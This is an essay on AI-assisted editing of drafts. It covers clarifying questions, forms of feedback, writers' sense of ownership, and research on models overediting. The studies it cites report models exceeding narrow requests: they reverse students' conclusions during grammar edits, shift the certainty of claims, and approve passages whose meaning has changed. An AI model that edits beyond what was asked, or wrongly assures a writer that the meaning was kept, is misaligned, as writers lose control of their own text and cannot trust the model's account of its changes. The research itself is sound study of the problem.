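An assistant can hedge by returning three complete versions of a speech, which leaves the writer with three speeches to read. It can also interrogate the writer with a questionnaire about audience, purpose, tone and length, even though half the answers are usually in the draft. A question is worth asking when the draft doesn't contain the answer and the answer would change the edits. But an assistant can also ask too little. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, studied AI agents that write software from incomplete instructions, and they list poor results and wasted computation among the possible consequences of guessing when the agent should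 have asked. Similarly, a writer loses time when they have to read and reject a whole rewrite.

A writer's hints can also affect whether the assistant should ask a clarifying question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hints, as well as explicit instructions, can override the Spec's weakest defaults, called guidelines. The advice on clarifying questions is a guideline, so a message like "due in 20 min pls fix" is reason enough to skip the question and state an assumption.

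These details come from the version of October 27, 2025, and OpenAI has updated the Spec three times since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the advice on clarifying questions in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates. The much larger update of October 29, 2026 reorganized the document around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, and removed most of the detailed rules on style. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, style should now depend more on what users prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. By his account, the model should still seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can. Covering the possible meanings works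 better for a question about Rochester than for a request for help with a speech.

The main addition for writers concerns memory. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform the model's understanding of what a person wants. Mowshowitz reports that the model should not overgeneralize from this material or let it override the details of a request. Suppose someone asked for more formal cover letters in March and asks for help with a eulogy in June. The assistant may reasonably remember that she prefers British spelling, but it should not conclude that she wants the eulogy to be formal.

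OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values. But an assistant that looks for a deeper intention behind "check the spelling" could easily end up rewriting the text. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The assistant can avoid this problem by stating its assumption so that the writer can reject it.

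OpenAI's models don't always follow the Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) ran 596 short test conversations covering every part of the Spec that deals with text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These scores combine all kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how often a model asks the right question about a draft, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

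### "Can you make this better?"

Suppose that three people each paste in a draft and type "Can you make this better?"

The first draft is a cover letter for a job as a warehouse supervisor, and the message adds that applications close at five. The genre, reader and deadline are clear, and the writer almost certainly wants to finish, so the assistant should do a medium edit straight away and say what it assumed: "I've kept your points in the same order and tightened the sentences. If you paste in the job advert, I can check that the letter answers it." The applicant also writes that he "helped with" a new stock system, and the assistant should ask whether he ran the project. If he did, the phrase undersells him, but if he didn't, changing it to "led" would make a false claim to an employer.

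The second draft is a best man's speech for a wedding on Saturday. The assistant lacks most of what it would need to improve the speech, including who will be in the room and whether the couple themselves tell the story about the canoe. A general polish would probably make it sound like other wedding speeches, the same problem as with the Valentine's card. The assistant should ask the best man what bothers him about the speech, perhaps asking whether it's the length or the jokes. The Spec encourages models to ask and start work at the same time where they can, so the assistant can also tell him that 900 words will take about seven minutes to say aloud, and point out a sentence too long for one breath. It should wait for his answer before changing the wording.

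The third draft is a lab report with a course number in the heading. The writer is probably a student whose instructor will grade the report and may restrict outside help. The assistant can again state an assumption and proceed: "I've assumed this is for a grade, so I've commented and left your wording alone. Does your course allow help with the writing itself?" One comment should ask which yield is right, because the table gives 78% and the conclusion gives 87%. If the report came from a company laboratory and a colleague was waiting for it, the assistant could do a medium edit instead, but it would still have to ask about the yield.

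## Choosing between a question, a comment, suggested wording and a rewrite

An assistant that knows what a writer wants still has to choose a form for its help. It can ask a question, comment on a problem, suggest wording for a sentence or two, or rewrite the whole passage. In that order, the forms give the helper more and more control over the text and leave the writer less and less to do. The invented paragraph below could come from a student's essay, a manager's email or a letter in a novel:

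> The council should keep the number 14 bus because it is important to the community. Many people rely on it for many reasons. It is often half empty in the mornings, but that is not the point. One man takes it to dialysis three times a week. So the bus is important and should stay.

In the third sentence, the writer acknowledges the best argument against the bus and then dismisses it. The example of the man on his way to dialysis might answer that argument, but the writer never connects the two.

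An assistant could ask, "You say the half-empty bus isn't the point. What is the point?" The writer then has to find an answer, decide where it belongs and write it. That could take half an hour, but everything added to the text is the writer's own. Questions fail when they are vague. "Could you say more about why this matters?" would fit almost any paragraph, and the writer would probably just add another sentence saying that the bus is important.

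A comment might read, "The half-empty bus is the council's best argument, and you dismiss it without answering it. The dialysis passenger could be your answer." The assistant has found the problem, and the writer only has to fix it. Comments fail when the writer can't act on them. "This paragraph lacks focus" is true, but a writer who knew how to focus it would probably have done so already.

When the assistant suggests wording, it also supplies the fix. It could offer this in place of the third and fourth sentences: "It is often half empty in the mornings, but one of the people on it is going to dialysis." The writer can decide in a few seconds, so it is easy to accept a sentence without reading it properly. This one drops "three times a week", which a hurried writer might not notice.

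A rewrite leaves the writer nothing to do except check it:

> The number 14 bus is often half empty in the mornings, but the council should keep it. One man takes it to dialysis three times a week. The council should consider how badly people need the bus as well as how many ride it.

The rewritten paragraph is better, and the assistant can produce it in a second or two. But to check it carefully, the writer has to compare the two versions line by line, which takes longer than reading a comment. The last sentence also adds a principle the writer never stated. This saves the writer some work if they believe the principle, but if they don't, the assistant has replaced their argument with its own, and they may accept the new sentence because it is reasonable.

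### Phrasing and number

How controlling a piece of feedback is depends on its phrasing as well as its form. In the 1990s the composition scholar Richard Straub studied how much control teachers exert through the phrasing of their comments. In a reply to critics of his article, he defended a distinction between "You need to place this paragraph at the start" and "I have some trouble following your point." The first is an order, while the second describes a reader's difficulty and lets the writer decide what to do about it.

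One critic, Jean Chandler, saw little difference between "Can you elaborate on this point?" and "I suggest you elaborate on this point." Straub conceded that "can you" questions might fit best under advice. A helper can phrase an instruction as a question, as Carino's tutor did with the play review. "Wouldn't it be stronger to open with the dialysis patient?" leaves the writer less freedom than a plain comment that the opening is dull. Suggested wording can be fairly mild if the assistant adds "something like this, if it's what you mean". Straub said that his categories showed typical degrees of control, "not a firm hierarchy", and the same is true of questions, comments, suggested wording and rewrites.

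Fife and O'Neill (1997), in *Re-seeing Research on Response*, objected that Straub had studied written comments without studying the classroom around them. They thought control also depends on who speaks first. A student who begins by assessing the draft helps decide what the conversation is about, however the teacher phrases the reply. A writer can easily do the same with an assistant by pasting in the bus paragraph and adding "I know the middle is weak but I like the ending," which sets limits on the answer.

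Students don't seem to want helpers to hold back their opinions. The University of Waterloo's *Types of response* lists Straub's seven kinds of comment in students' order of preference, with explanations first and advice second. In one of its examples of an explanation, a reader wanted to hear more about the writer's relationship with a brother. In *Students' Reactions to Teacher Comments*, Straub (1997) surveyed 142 first-year students about which comments they found useful, and Wingard and Geosits (2014) summarize the result as a preference for clear, specific comments. Wingard and Geosits also cite research in which students valued both directive and nondirective comments.

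Blunt commands sometimes work well. Gascoigne (2004) took an earlier study of advanced students of English and repeated it with beginners in a second language. It found that imperatives of four or five words tended to produce successful revisions. A beginner may have to work out what a polite hint means before acting on it, but "Add an example here" is hard to misread. Gascoigne concluded that the best type of feedback depends on the setting.

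The number of comments matters as well. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How to talk with a student who isn’t there* notes that students say they like getting a lot of comments, but that a paper covered in them may demoralize a student and draw attention to mechanical fixes. It advises teachers to pick the few problems that would most improve the draft. Fatigue helps keep teachers from commenting too much, but an assistant can write forty comments in a few seconds, and a writer who works through them all will be carrying out the assistant's plan for the text.

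### Why argument usually comes before sentences

A long list of comments also hides which ones matter. Sommers (1982), in *Responding to Student Writing*, found this problem when she, Brannon and Knoblauch studied how 35 teachers at New York University and the University of Oklahoma commented on first and second drafts. One teacher told a student in the same sentence to "Check your commas and semi-colons" and to "think more about what you are thinking about".

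Sommers gives the example of a student's paragraph on why the Super Bowl is so popular. The teacher corrected the sentences between the lines and, in the margin, told the student to develop the paragraph. These instructions conflict, since a student who develops the paragraph will probably replace many of the corrected sentences. The corrections also suggest that the paragraph is nearly finished. Sommers used the term "appropriation" for the way students in the study tended to make the changes the teacher asked for and avoid riskier ones, even when they sensed that the draft needed them.

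Early corrections therefore waste work and distract the writer, which is the main reason to deal with argument and structure first. Writers are also less willing to cut a sentence after getting it right. In another essay, a student argued that nuclear power was the least bad option, and also that it was quite safe. Each argument makes the other look doubtful. Sommers thought the teacher should have pointed out this conflict, which editing the sentences would not have fixed.

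Writing centers had been making a similar change. According to *Tutoring Style, Tutoring Strategy*, they began to replace grammar drills in the 1970s and early 1980s with an approach that puts "higher-order concerns" such as argument and organization ahead of "later-order" ones such as punctuation. East Carolina University's *Responding to Student Writing* still recommends this approach. It suits drafts that can still change, but it doesn't suit a finished letter that goes out in an hour.

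Sommers also found that most of the teachers' comments would have fit any other paper. A student who reads "Be specific" can't tell which claim a reader doubted or what information was missing. For comparison, the researchers ran one essay through Writer's Workbench, a set of programs from Bell Laboratories, which listed spelling and punctuation errors and flagged wordy phrases within minutes. Sommers found its language calm compared with the "hostility and mean-spiritedness" of most of the teachers' comments. Unlike a current assistant, the software could not have detected that the two arguments about nuclear power conflicted.

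AI can also help with comments on content. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Some students received comments that the teaching assistants wrote alone, and others received comments prepared with AI suggestions, which the teaching assistants could adopt, edit or reject. The second group received comments that were easier to act on and produced better revisions. But the instructors had written detailed marking criteria and a person checked each suggestion, so a chatbot working alone from a one-line request might do worse.

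According to Rutz in *Recovering the Conversation*, Sommers later said that her 1982 essay reflected "the absence of any 'real' students". Rutz agreed, and considered the essay mainly a criticism of texts despite its interviews. The essay is therefore better evidence of what teachers wrote than of how students received it. The experiments with AI tools are more useful for judging the effect on writers, although most measure only how writers feel.

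### What suggested wording does to felt ownership

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested whether writers still feel that a text is theirs when an AI supplies some of the sentences. They recruited 176 adults, mostly graduates, in the United States, Britain and Canada through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant wrote three pieces of at least 200 words, in varying order. These were a business email without AI help, a proposal for a new product feature with an "Ask AI" button, and a cover letter with an "Ask Emma" button. The researchers introduced Emma as a coach for style and tone. Pressing either button made one short sentence appear in grey at the cursor, and the writer could accept or ignore it.

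For style personalization, half of the participants also supplied a sample of their earlier writing. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind both buttons, summarized each sample as five style traits and tried to match them.

After each piece, participants rated their ownership of the text, their responsibility for it, and their personal and emotional connection to it. The researchers averaged these ratings into a seven-point score, which was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Yet only about 30% of the words in the assisted pieces came from accepted suggestions, and the writers had asked for every suggestion.

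Participants found the work easier with help, rating the effort about 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale. They also made about half as many edits and were more satisfied with the assisted pieces, but they did not finish reliably faster. Two trained raters and GPT-4o scored the proposals 0.28 points out of seven lower than the emails. The cover letters scored 0.18 points lower than the emails, but that difference may be due to chance.

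Calling the AI a coach did not prevent writers from feeling less ownership of their text, perhaps because Emma, the coach, supplied ready-made sentences just as the other button did. The researchers had told the model to continue the text with exactly one sentence of fewer than 20 words, without explanation. The result therefore doesn't show how writers would respond to a coach that asked questions or made comments.

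Personalization helped more. It raised felt ownership by 0.43 points on average, though that average includes the email, which had no suggestions to personalize. About two-thirds of the gain came from the cover letter, where ownership rose by about 0.86 points. The proposal's gain of about 0.34 points was small enough to be chance. The cover letter scored 1.23 points below the email without personalization and 0.47 points below it with personalization.

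Writers in the personalized group also accepted more AI text, by about five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think this is because suggestions in a writer's own style feel like an extension of what the writer meant. The writers may also have been less likely to notice words that were not theirs. The experiment can't separate these explanations, which have quite different implications for ownership in the sense of who decides.

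Without a writing sample, Emma tended to use stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset". After one participant supplied a creative piece about the joy of gardening, Emma described the effect of a software tool as "akin to breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". That is less generic, but an employer would find it very strange. People write differently for different readers, so an assistant that imitates someone's style should work from a sample of the same kind of writing.

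The main weakness of the study is that each kind of help came with a different kind of document. People may feel less attached to a cover letter than to an email even when they write both alone, so AI may not explain all of the drop. The comparison between people with and without personalization is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random. Participants could also earn up to $10 extra for writing that scored well, and they knew the score would reward complex sentences and advanced vocabulary. That gave them a reason to accept suggestions they might have refused in a real letter.

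### Comments and questions in other experiments

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared comments with chat replies, which often contained whole rewritten passages. Twenty-two university students revised sample essays from an American college admissions test, with eight minutes for each. When the task was to fix grammar, word choice and style, students who used the chat changed 22.5% of the document, while those who got short comments attached to particular passages changed 6.8%. Students pasted in about 199 words at a time from the chat, but about 35 when they worked from comments. One participant who used the chat "kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay."

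Students agreed much more strongly that they were the main contributor when they worked from comments, with an average rating of 4.0 against 2.3. They also found the comments much more mentally demanding, though no more frustrating. When the task was to improve argument and organization, they changed about the same share of the document either way. The students worked on other people's essays, so the experiment can't show whether comments preserve a writer's voice.

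Chen and Gero (2026) found in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* that people felt more ownership of their writing with a chatbot that only asked questions than with an ordinary one. Twenty-four people wrote answers of 50 to 80 words alone, with an ordinary chatbot, and with six chatbots that the researchers had made harder to use. One of the six, Elenchus, replied only with questions. On a five-point scale, felt ownership averaged 2.0 with the ordinary chatbot, about 4.3 with Elenchus and 4.7 when people wrote alone. People also remembered about twice as much of what they had written with Elenchus as with the ordinary chatbot.

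But people took longer to answer with Elenchus than with no help at all. They needed about six minutes per answer, compared with about three with the ordinary chatbot. The researchers didn't rate the answers, so the questions may have improved them. One participant found the questions useful for working out what to think. Another had already settled on an argument, wanted facts to support it, and found further questions frustrating.

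Another of the six chatbots blurred its reply unless the user held down four keys at once. That also raised felt ownership by a full point, although holding down keys doesn't improve the writing. Felt ownership seems to depend partly on how much a person had to do, so a company could raise it by making its product harder to use. Felt ownership is worth protecting, but a high score doesn't show that the feedback was good.

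Writers feel more ownership when they start the text themselves. *PeerPen* (2026) tested a tool for writing supportive replies in online mental health groups. Participants felt more secure about ownership if they drafted a reply and then used AI to strengthen it. Two felt they were mostly cleaning up the system's text. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier findings that people felt more ownership of AI-assisted stories when they wrote longer instructions, and when they worked suggestions into the text by hand instead of having the software insert them. An assistant can therefore put suggested wording beside the draft, so that the writer has to choose it and fit it in.

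Ownership depends on more than effort. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people reported weaker ownership when the writing didn't reflect their personal style or when they weren't proud of the result. A writer who does all the work may still feel little ownership of a letter that turns out badly.

### A student, a manager and a novelist

If the bus paragraph comes from a student's essay, the assistant should start with the question. The student has to learn to answer an objection, and "What is the point?" prompts the student to supply the missing step. If the student replies, "I suppose that some people really need it," the essay now has a principle that came from the student. If the student is stuck, the assistant should move on to the comment and explain that a writer who raises an objection has to answer it, since rephrasing the question would only waste the student's time. The rewrite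 would supply the argument that the student was supposed to make.

Now suppose the manager of a dialysis clinic is emailing the council before a consultation closes at noon, and wants something ready to send. The rewrite is the best choice here, and at three sentences it is short enough for the manager to check properly. The assistant should point out that the rewrite's last sentence makes a new claim. It should also ask how many patients take the bus, because only the manager knows, and if there are twelve, the email should say so.

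For the novelist, the paragraph is a letter from a character, a retired man who lives alone. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites research suggesting that whole-paragraph suggestions can improve a text but reduce the writer's sense of ownership. Here a rewrite would also damage the text by making the old man sound like a transport consultant. Even the suggested sentence would do harm, because it connects the half-empty bus to the dialysis, which the character may be trying not to do. The novelist needs a comment that reports what a reader noticed, such as "I began to suspect that the man going to dialysis is the man writing the letter." She then knows the letter had this effect on a reader, and if she didn't plan it, she can decide whether she wants it.

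## Editing no more than was asked

The novelist keeps control of her character's letter by accepting a comment but no new wording. A writer who wants a text corrected has to let the assistant change it, and relies on the assistant to change no more than was asked. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this problem by watching people write with a model's help and by giving models finished essays to edit. The student's essay whose comparison Claude Haiku reversed during a grammar edit comes from their study.

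In the first part, the experiment with essays on money and happiness, the researchers randomly assigned access to a model. Before running their analyses, they sorted the 55 people with access into heavy and light users by reading their transcripts and essays and by asking how much of the text the model had written. Heavy users had the model generate much of the essay, while light users ignored it or mostly asked it for information. The reported statistics imply about 26 heavy users.

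Light users wrote essays much like those of people without a model, and rated them similarly. Heavy users' essays contained about half as many pronouns and, according to GPT-4o's classification, were 69% more likely to take no side on the question.

These figures don't show that the model made anyone neutral, since people chose how heavily to use it. Comparing all 55 people who had the model with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. The distinction between light and heavy use is also unclear. One light user pasted in a draft saying that "laughing at a great joke with family requires no capital" and asked how to make it clearer. The model suggested "spending time with loved ones, witnessing breathtaking moments, or simply enjoying nature", and the final essay has that list instead of the joke.

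### Eighty-six essays on self-driving cars

The second part is closer to what happens when someone asks for an edit. The students who wrote the 86 essays on self-driving cars had also revised them after receiving an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without those comments. They used five instructions, called general, minimal, grammar, completion and expansion. The last two ask for new material, so only the first three can show overediting.

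One student's essay began with a car crash that had injured some of a roommate's friends, weighed the arguments, and ended wary of self-driving cars, with the student unwilling to buy one. In its general revision, GPT-5 mini added "impaired driving judgment" as a partial cause of the crash, which the student had not said, and changed the conclusion to "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". In the "minimal" version, it added that the accident "has haunted me". The grammar edit was much closer to the draft but still added a closing sentence about "new risks and uncertainties that give me pause".

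The "minimal" results show how models rewrite when they aren't asked to keep their changes small. The instruction was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." Pronouns fell by 31% to 56% and adjectives rose by 40% to 87%, while the students' own revisions typically changed each class of word by less than 5%. A human editor given the same instruction might also replace most of the sentences, so these figures don't show that the models ignored a request for small changes.

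"Revise this essay for grammar" is a much narrower request, and the models mostly kept to it. The researchers estimated changes in meaning by converting each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for essays with similar content. On one embedding measure, grammar edits by Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.04 to 0.05, while their "minimal" rewrites moved them by 0.24 to 0.35. On another, the shift from a grammar edit roughly tripled when the model also had the expert's comments, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Those comments told the students how to improve their essays, so they conflicted with the request for grammar corrections.

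The researchers write that models frequently changed a student's conclusion even in grammar edits, but they give examples rather than a count. All the essays were about self-driving cars, so the drift toward approving of them may have no equivalent in essays on other topics, such as school uniforms. The three models were also small and cheap.

The students' own revisions are also a doubtful baseline. According to *Towards Automated Document Revision* (2022), about half of the edits in this collection changed content and the other half made surface corrections. The student who wrote about the crash changed position too, arguing in the second draft that "we should not popularize self-driven cars". Most editors wouldn't make so big a change to someone else's essay, but the student was entitled to. A copyeditor with the same instruction would have been a better comparison, but the study had none.

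### Measuring the size of an edit

The simplest measure of an edit is the word edit rate, which is the smallest number of words you would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the number of words in the original. Speech researchers call the same calculation the word error rate. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) used it to measure how much people edited drafts that an AI wrote for them.

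The invented sentence "I think the pills may helps my knee." has eight words and one error. Changing "helps" to "help" replaces one word, so the word edit rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. If an assistant instead returns "The pills are definitely helping my knee recover.", it has deleted "I think" (two edits), turned "may helps" into "are definitely helping" (three edits) and inserted "recover" (one edit). Ignoring capitals, the rate is 6/8, or 75%.

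Abdulhai and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares how often each word occurs in two texts and ignores the order. Let P(w) be the share of the first text's words that are the word w, let Q(w) be its share in the second, and let M(w) be the average of the two. Then, adding up over all the words:

JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂[Q(w)/M(w)]

The result runs from 0, when the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, to 1, when they have no words in common. A word that occurs in only one text adds half its share, while a word with the same share in both adds nothing. In the example, every word has a share of 1/8, so each unmatched word adds 1/16. The correction leaves two unmatched words, "helps" and "help", which gives 0.125. The rewrite leaves four in each text, which gives 0.5.

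In the essay study, the students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Given the expert's comments, Claude Haiku averaged 0.48 in its general revisions, and the three models averaged between 0.57 and 0.62 in the "minimal" ones. The "minimal" instruction therefore led Claude Haiku to replace more vocabulary than a plain request to revise did, another sign that it worked as a request for a rewrite. The study's charts label these averages as distances, which often means the square root of the divergence, so they may not be on the same scale as the example.

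Neither measure detects changes in meaning. If an editor turns "The perks do not outweigh the cons" into "The cons do not outweigh the perks", the word edit rate is 2/7, or 29%, and the JSD is 0. Replacing "may" with "will" in a 500-word essay gives a word edit rate of 0.2%. A high score after a request for proofreading is good evidence of overediting, but a low score doesn't show that the edit preserved the author's meaning.

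### Minimal and fluency edits

Researchers who build grammar-correction software were arguing about how much to change long before chatbots. They distinguish minimal edits, which fix errors and otherwise keep the writer's phrasing, from fluency edits, which also make the sentence sound natural. *JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) corrects a learner's sentence about advertisers both ways. The original reads "they just creat impression such well that people are drag to buy it." The minimal edit changes this to "create an impression so well that people are dragged to buy it", while the fluency edit has "create such a good impression that people are compelled to buy it".

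A minimal correction can make a sentence grammatical but leave it unnatural. Napoles and colleagues thought that the field had concentrated too much on such corrections, so they published 1,511 sentences, each with four corrected versions edited to sound natural as well as grammatical. They still told their correctors to keep the original words and structure as far as possible. They also found that one system that produced fluent sentences changed the meaning of 15 out of a sample of 100. It turned a complaint that an advertisement had made someone buy something unplanned into "First, please let me buy something bad."

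Researchers usually score software that makes minimal edits on its precision, the share of its changes that human correctors also made, and its recall, the share of the human corrections that it made. The usual combined score gives precision more weight because, as *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains, the field considers a wrong change worse than a missed error. Scoring for fluency edits is less strict and allows broader rewrites if they improve the sentence, according to the survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025). Changing text that was already correct is a kind of overediting that the field calls overcorrection.

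Larger models overcorrect too. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models, mostly on essays by learners of English. When asked only to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than Haiku, had a precision of 58%, meaning that human correctors had not made about two in five of its changes. Some of those changes may still have been reasonable. When the researchers asked for minimal edits and ruled out paraphrasing, its precision rose to 70%, but its recall fell from 51% to 31%, so it left more errors uncorrected.

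More detailed instructions reduce this trade-off. Adding eight worked examples brought Claude Opus 4.6's recall back to 41% and kept its precision at 66%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82% precision on a separate test and nearly matched the best specialized software when it was given examples, prompts the researchers had refined by trial and error, and sentences in batches of 15. Few people who type "check my grammar" will write such a prompt, so the company that makes the assistant would have to build in the restraint.

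### When the edit changes how sure the writer sounds

Grammar scores don't show whether an edit preserves the strength of a claim. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, changed claims when editing 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked only to polish a paragraph, none of the models added more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning reviewers, had much the same effect as asking for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review.

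The newest models can keep to a narrow request, but they also seem to take a request to check claims as permission to change them. Two doctoral students compared 58 of the claims in GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers, and agreed that 28 of the changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. But the model had seen only one paragraph of each paper. In one case, the authors claimed that a journal's summaries simplified the science more than others did, and their readability scores confirmed it. GPT-6 Astra wrote instead that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification". If the model had asked about the evidence, the authors could have pointed to the scores. In the 28 cases where a change was warranted, asking would have let the authors fix the claim themselves.

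Other studies found that models instead made writing sound more certain. *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models hedged paragraphs and asked them to make the text "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". The models strengthened or embellished the claims in all 45 cases. Explicit rules against doing so cut the rate to around 60%. The word "compelling" probably explains part of the difference from Liao and colleagues' result, because it encourages stronger claims in a way that "polish" alone does not. Liao and colleagues also mainly counted added doubts, so their main figures would have missed a deleted "perhaps".

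*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu et al., 2026) had five mostly small models paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Depending on the model, 38% to 64% of the paraphrases expressed a different degree of certainty, and most of the models raised it more often than they lowered it. One small model, paraphrasing a radiology report, presented a possible explanation for a patient's scan as definite. The exact rates are uncertain because another model judged the paraphrases, and human judges agreed only weakly with one another on the same kind of comparison. Paraphrasing also involves much more rewriting than correcting does. Still, *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words became 23% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after chatbots arrived, which fits the pattern but doesn't prove that AI editing caused the decline.

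### Why models overedit

The wording of the request clearly matters. The experiments with grammar prompts and with "polish" point that way, and the cleanest evidence comes from code, where researchers can plant an error and so know the smallest possible repair. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted small bugs in 400 short programs. Changing one line would have fixed one of them, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, and the result passed the same tests. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request cut the average amount of unnecessary change by about a third. It also slightly raised the share of repairs that worked, so restraint had no downside here, unlike in the grammar experiments.

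Zhu and colleagues also found that extra reasoning reduced overediting in some models and increased it in others. Within one family of models, the largest made bigger unnecessary changes than the second largest. These results may not apply to prose, but they don't suggest that writers can rely on bigger models to solve the problem.

Overcorrection is also partly due to chance. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes running the same model several times and using a vote to decide which edits to keep. This reduces overcorrection, which implies that many needless changes appear in one run but not the next.

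Explanations that trace overediting to training are more speculative. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* links overcorrection to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict likely text. A model trained that way might well replace an unusual phrase with a common one. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that later training on people's ratings rewards prose that pleases most readers, whatever a particular writer meant. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested its explanation by comparing models with and without the training in question. Zhu and colleagues reduced overediting by training a model further with rewards for small repairs, but that doesn't show that earlier training caused the problem.

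Karpo and Chernodub noticed that models made fewer changes per sentence when they received many sentences at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when it got them one at a time and 51% when it got 120 together. The researchers conjecture that a long input leaves the model too little attention for stylistic changes, but they did not test this.

### A procedure for editing within the request

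Suppose that a woman is sending this invented letter to her local paper tonight and asks an assistant to check the spelling and grammar:

> I've been swiming at Marsh Lane since 1988. It is probably the reason I'm still walking, and my doctor half agrees. In March the council cut the early sessions. I don't think they should of closed it without asking us. It's a cold, stupid, lovely building and I would like it back.

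The assistant should first separate errors, which the writer would fix as soon as she noticed them, from choices, which she could defend if asked. The errors here are "swiming" and "should of". "Cold, stupid, lovely" is an odd set of adjectives, but it is a choice because she plainly means all three.

The assistant should then leave alone the words that show how sure the writer is and where she stands, such as "probably", "half agrees" and "I don't think". Cutting them as padding would make her letter punchier, but she would be telling the whole town that the pool saved her legs and that her doctor fully agrees. The assistant should also keep the first person, because "Residents value the facility" would sound like someone else wrote it.

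The assistant can't correct one remaining problem. The letter's writer says that the council cut the early sessions and then that it closed "it", which could mean the sessions or the whole pool. Only she knows which, so the assistant should keep her wording and ask. It could reply, "I changed 'swiming' to 'swimming' and 'should of' to 'should have', and nothing else. Did the council close the pool or only the early sessions? The letter could mean either." Those edits change two of 52 words, a word edit rate of about 4%.

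Some sentences are too tangled for this approach. One learner in *JFLEG* wrote about a World Cup in which "as many conch wanna term work". The human corrector took this to mean that many coaches wanted teamwork, which is probably right. An assistant talking to the writer can do better by asking whether that reading is correct.

If the request is broader, the assistant will have to make changes that aren't corrections, and it should explain each one. If the paper has a 50-word limit, for example, the assistant could cut "In March" and say that it did so to meet the limit. The writer can then object that the date matters because the council held its consultation in April. Without the note, she might not notice the cut. In a long document, the assistant can group identical corrections, such as "changed 'it's' to 'its' in six places", but it should list every change to the content separately.

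Someone who asks for natural-sounding English is asking for fluency edits, so minimal edits would not be enough. The assistant can reorder clauses and replace phrases, but it still has no permission to turn "may" into "will". The writer also needs more help checking a broad edit, because a small change of meaning is harder to see when much of the surrounding text has changed.

Models also have trouble judging whether an edit has preserved the meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) planted one change of certainty, frequency or precision in each of 80 passages and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed, but 60 of 77 when the text around the altered sentence had also been rewritten. In one case it approved a passage while describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always'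 shift". Most of the rewrites that Kaliutau examined closely may have contained other changes of meaning too, which would make the approvals even less justified.

A short checklist helped a great deal. When Kaliutau told the models to check each claim's qualifications, negations, frequency, scope and causes, DeepSeek V4 Flash approved only one of 78, though Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. An assistant should therefore run through such a list before it returns an edit, but its assurance that the meaning hasn't changed isn't enough. Kaliutau recommends putting the original words next to the edited sentence when the strength of a claim matters, so that a person can compare them.

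Even after several rounds of editing, the latest version should be compared with the writer's own draft. Belem and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. After one round, 20% of the sentences sounded more certain than the original, and after five rounds 40% did. Someone who compared each version only with the previous one could approve five small changes without noticing their combined effect.

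## Dialect, second-language English and whose standard applies

The letter about the swimming pool was easy to edit because its writer would have fixed "swiming" as soon as she noticed it. That test for an error fails with many writers. The woman whose grandfather "never wrote nothing down" might see nothing to fix, because in many dialects of English a second negative reinforces the first. A man who learned English as an adult might also leave "I am agree" alone, but only because he doesn't know that English speakers say "I agree". Both phrases are wrong by the rules in a grammar book, but she might resent a silent correction, while he would probably welcome one.

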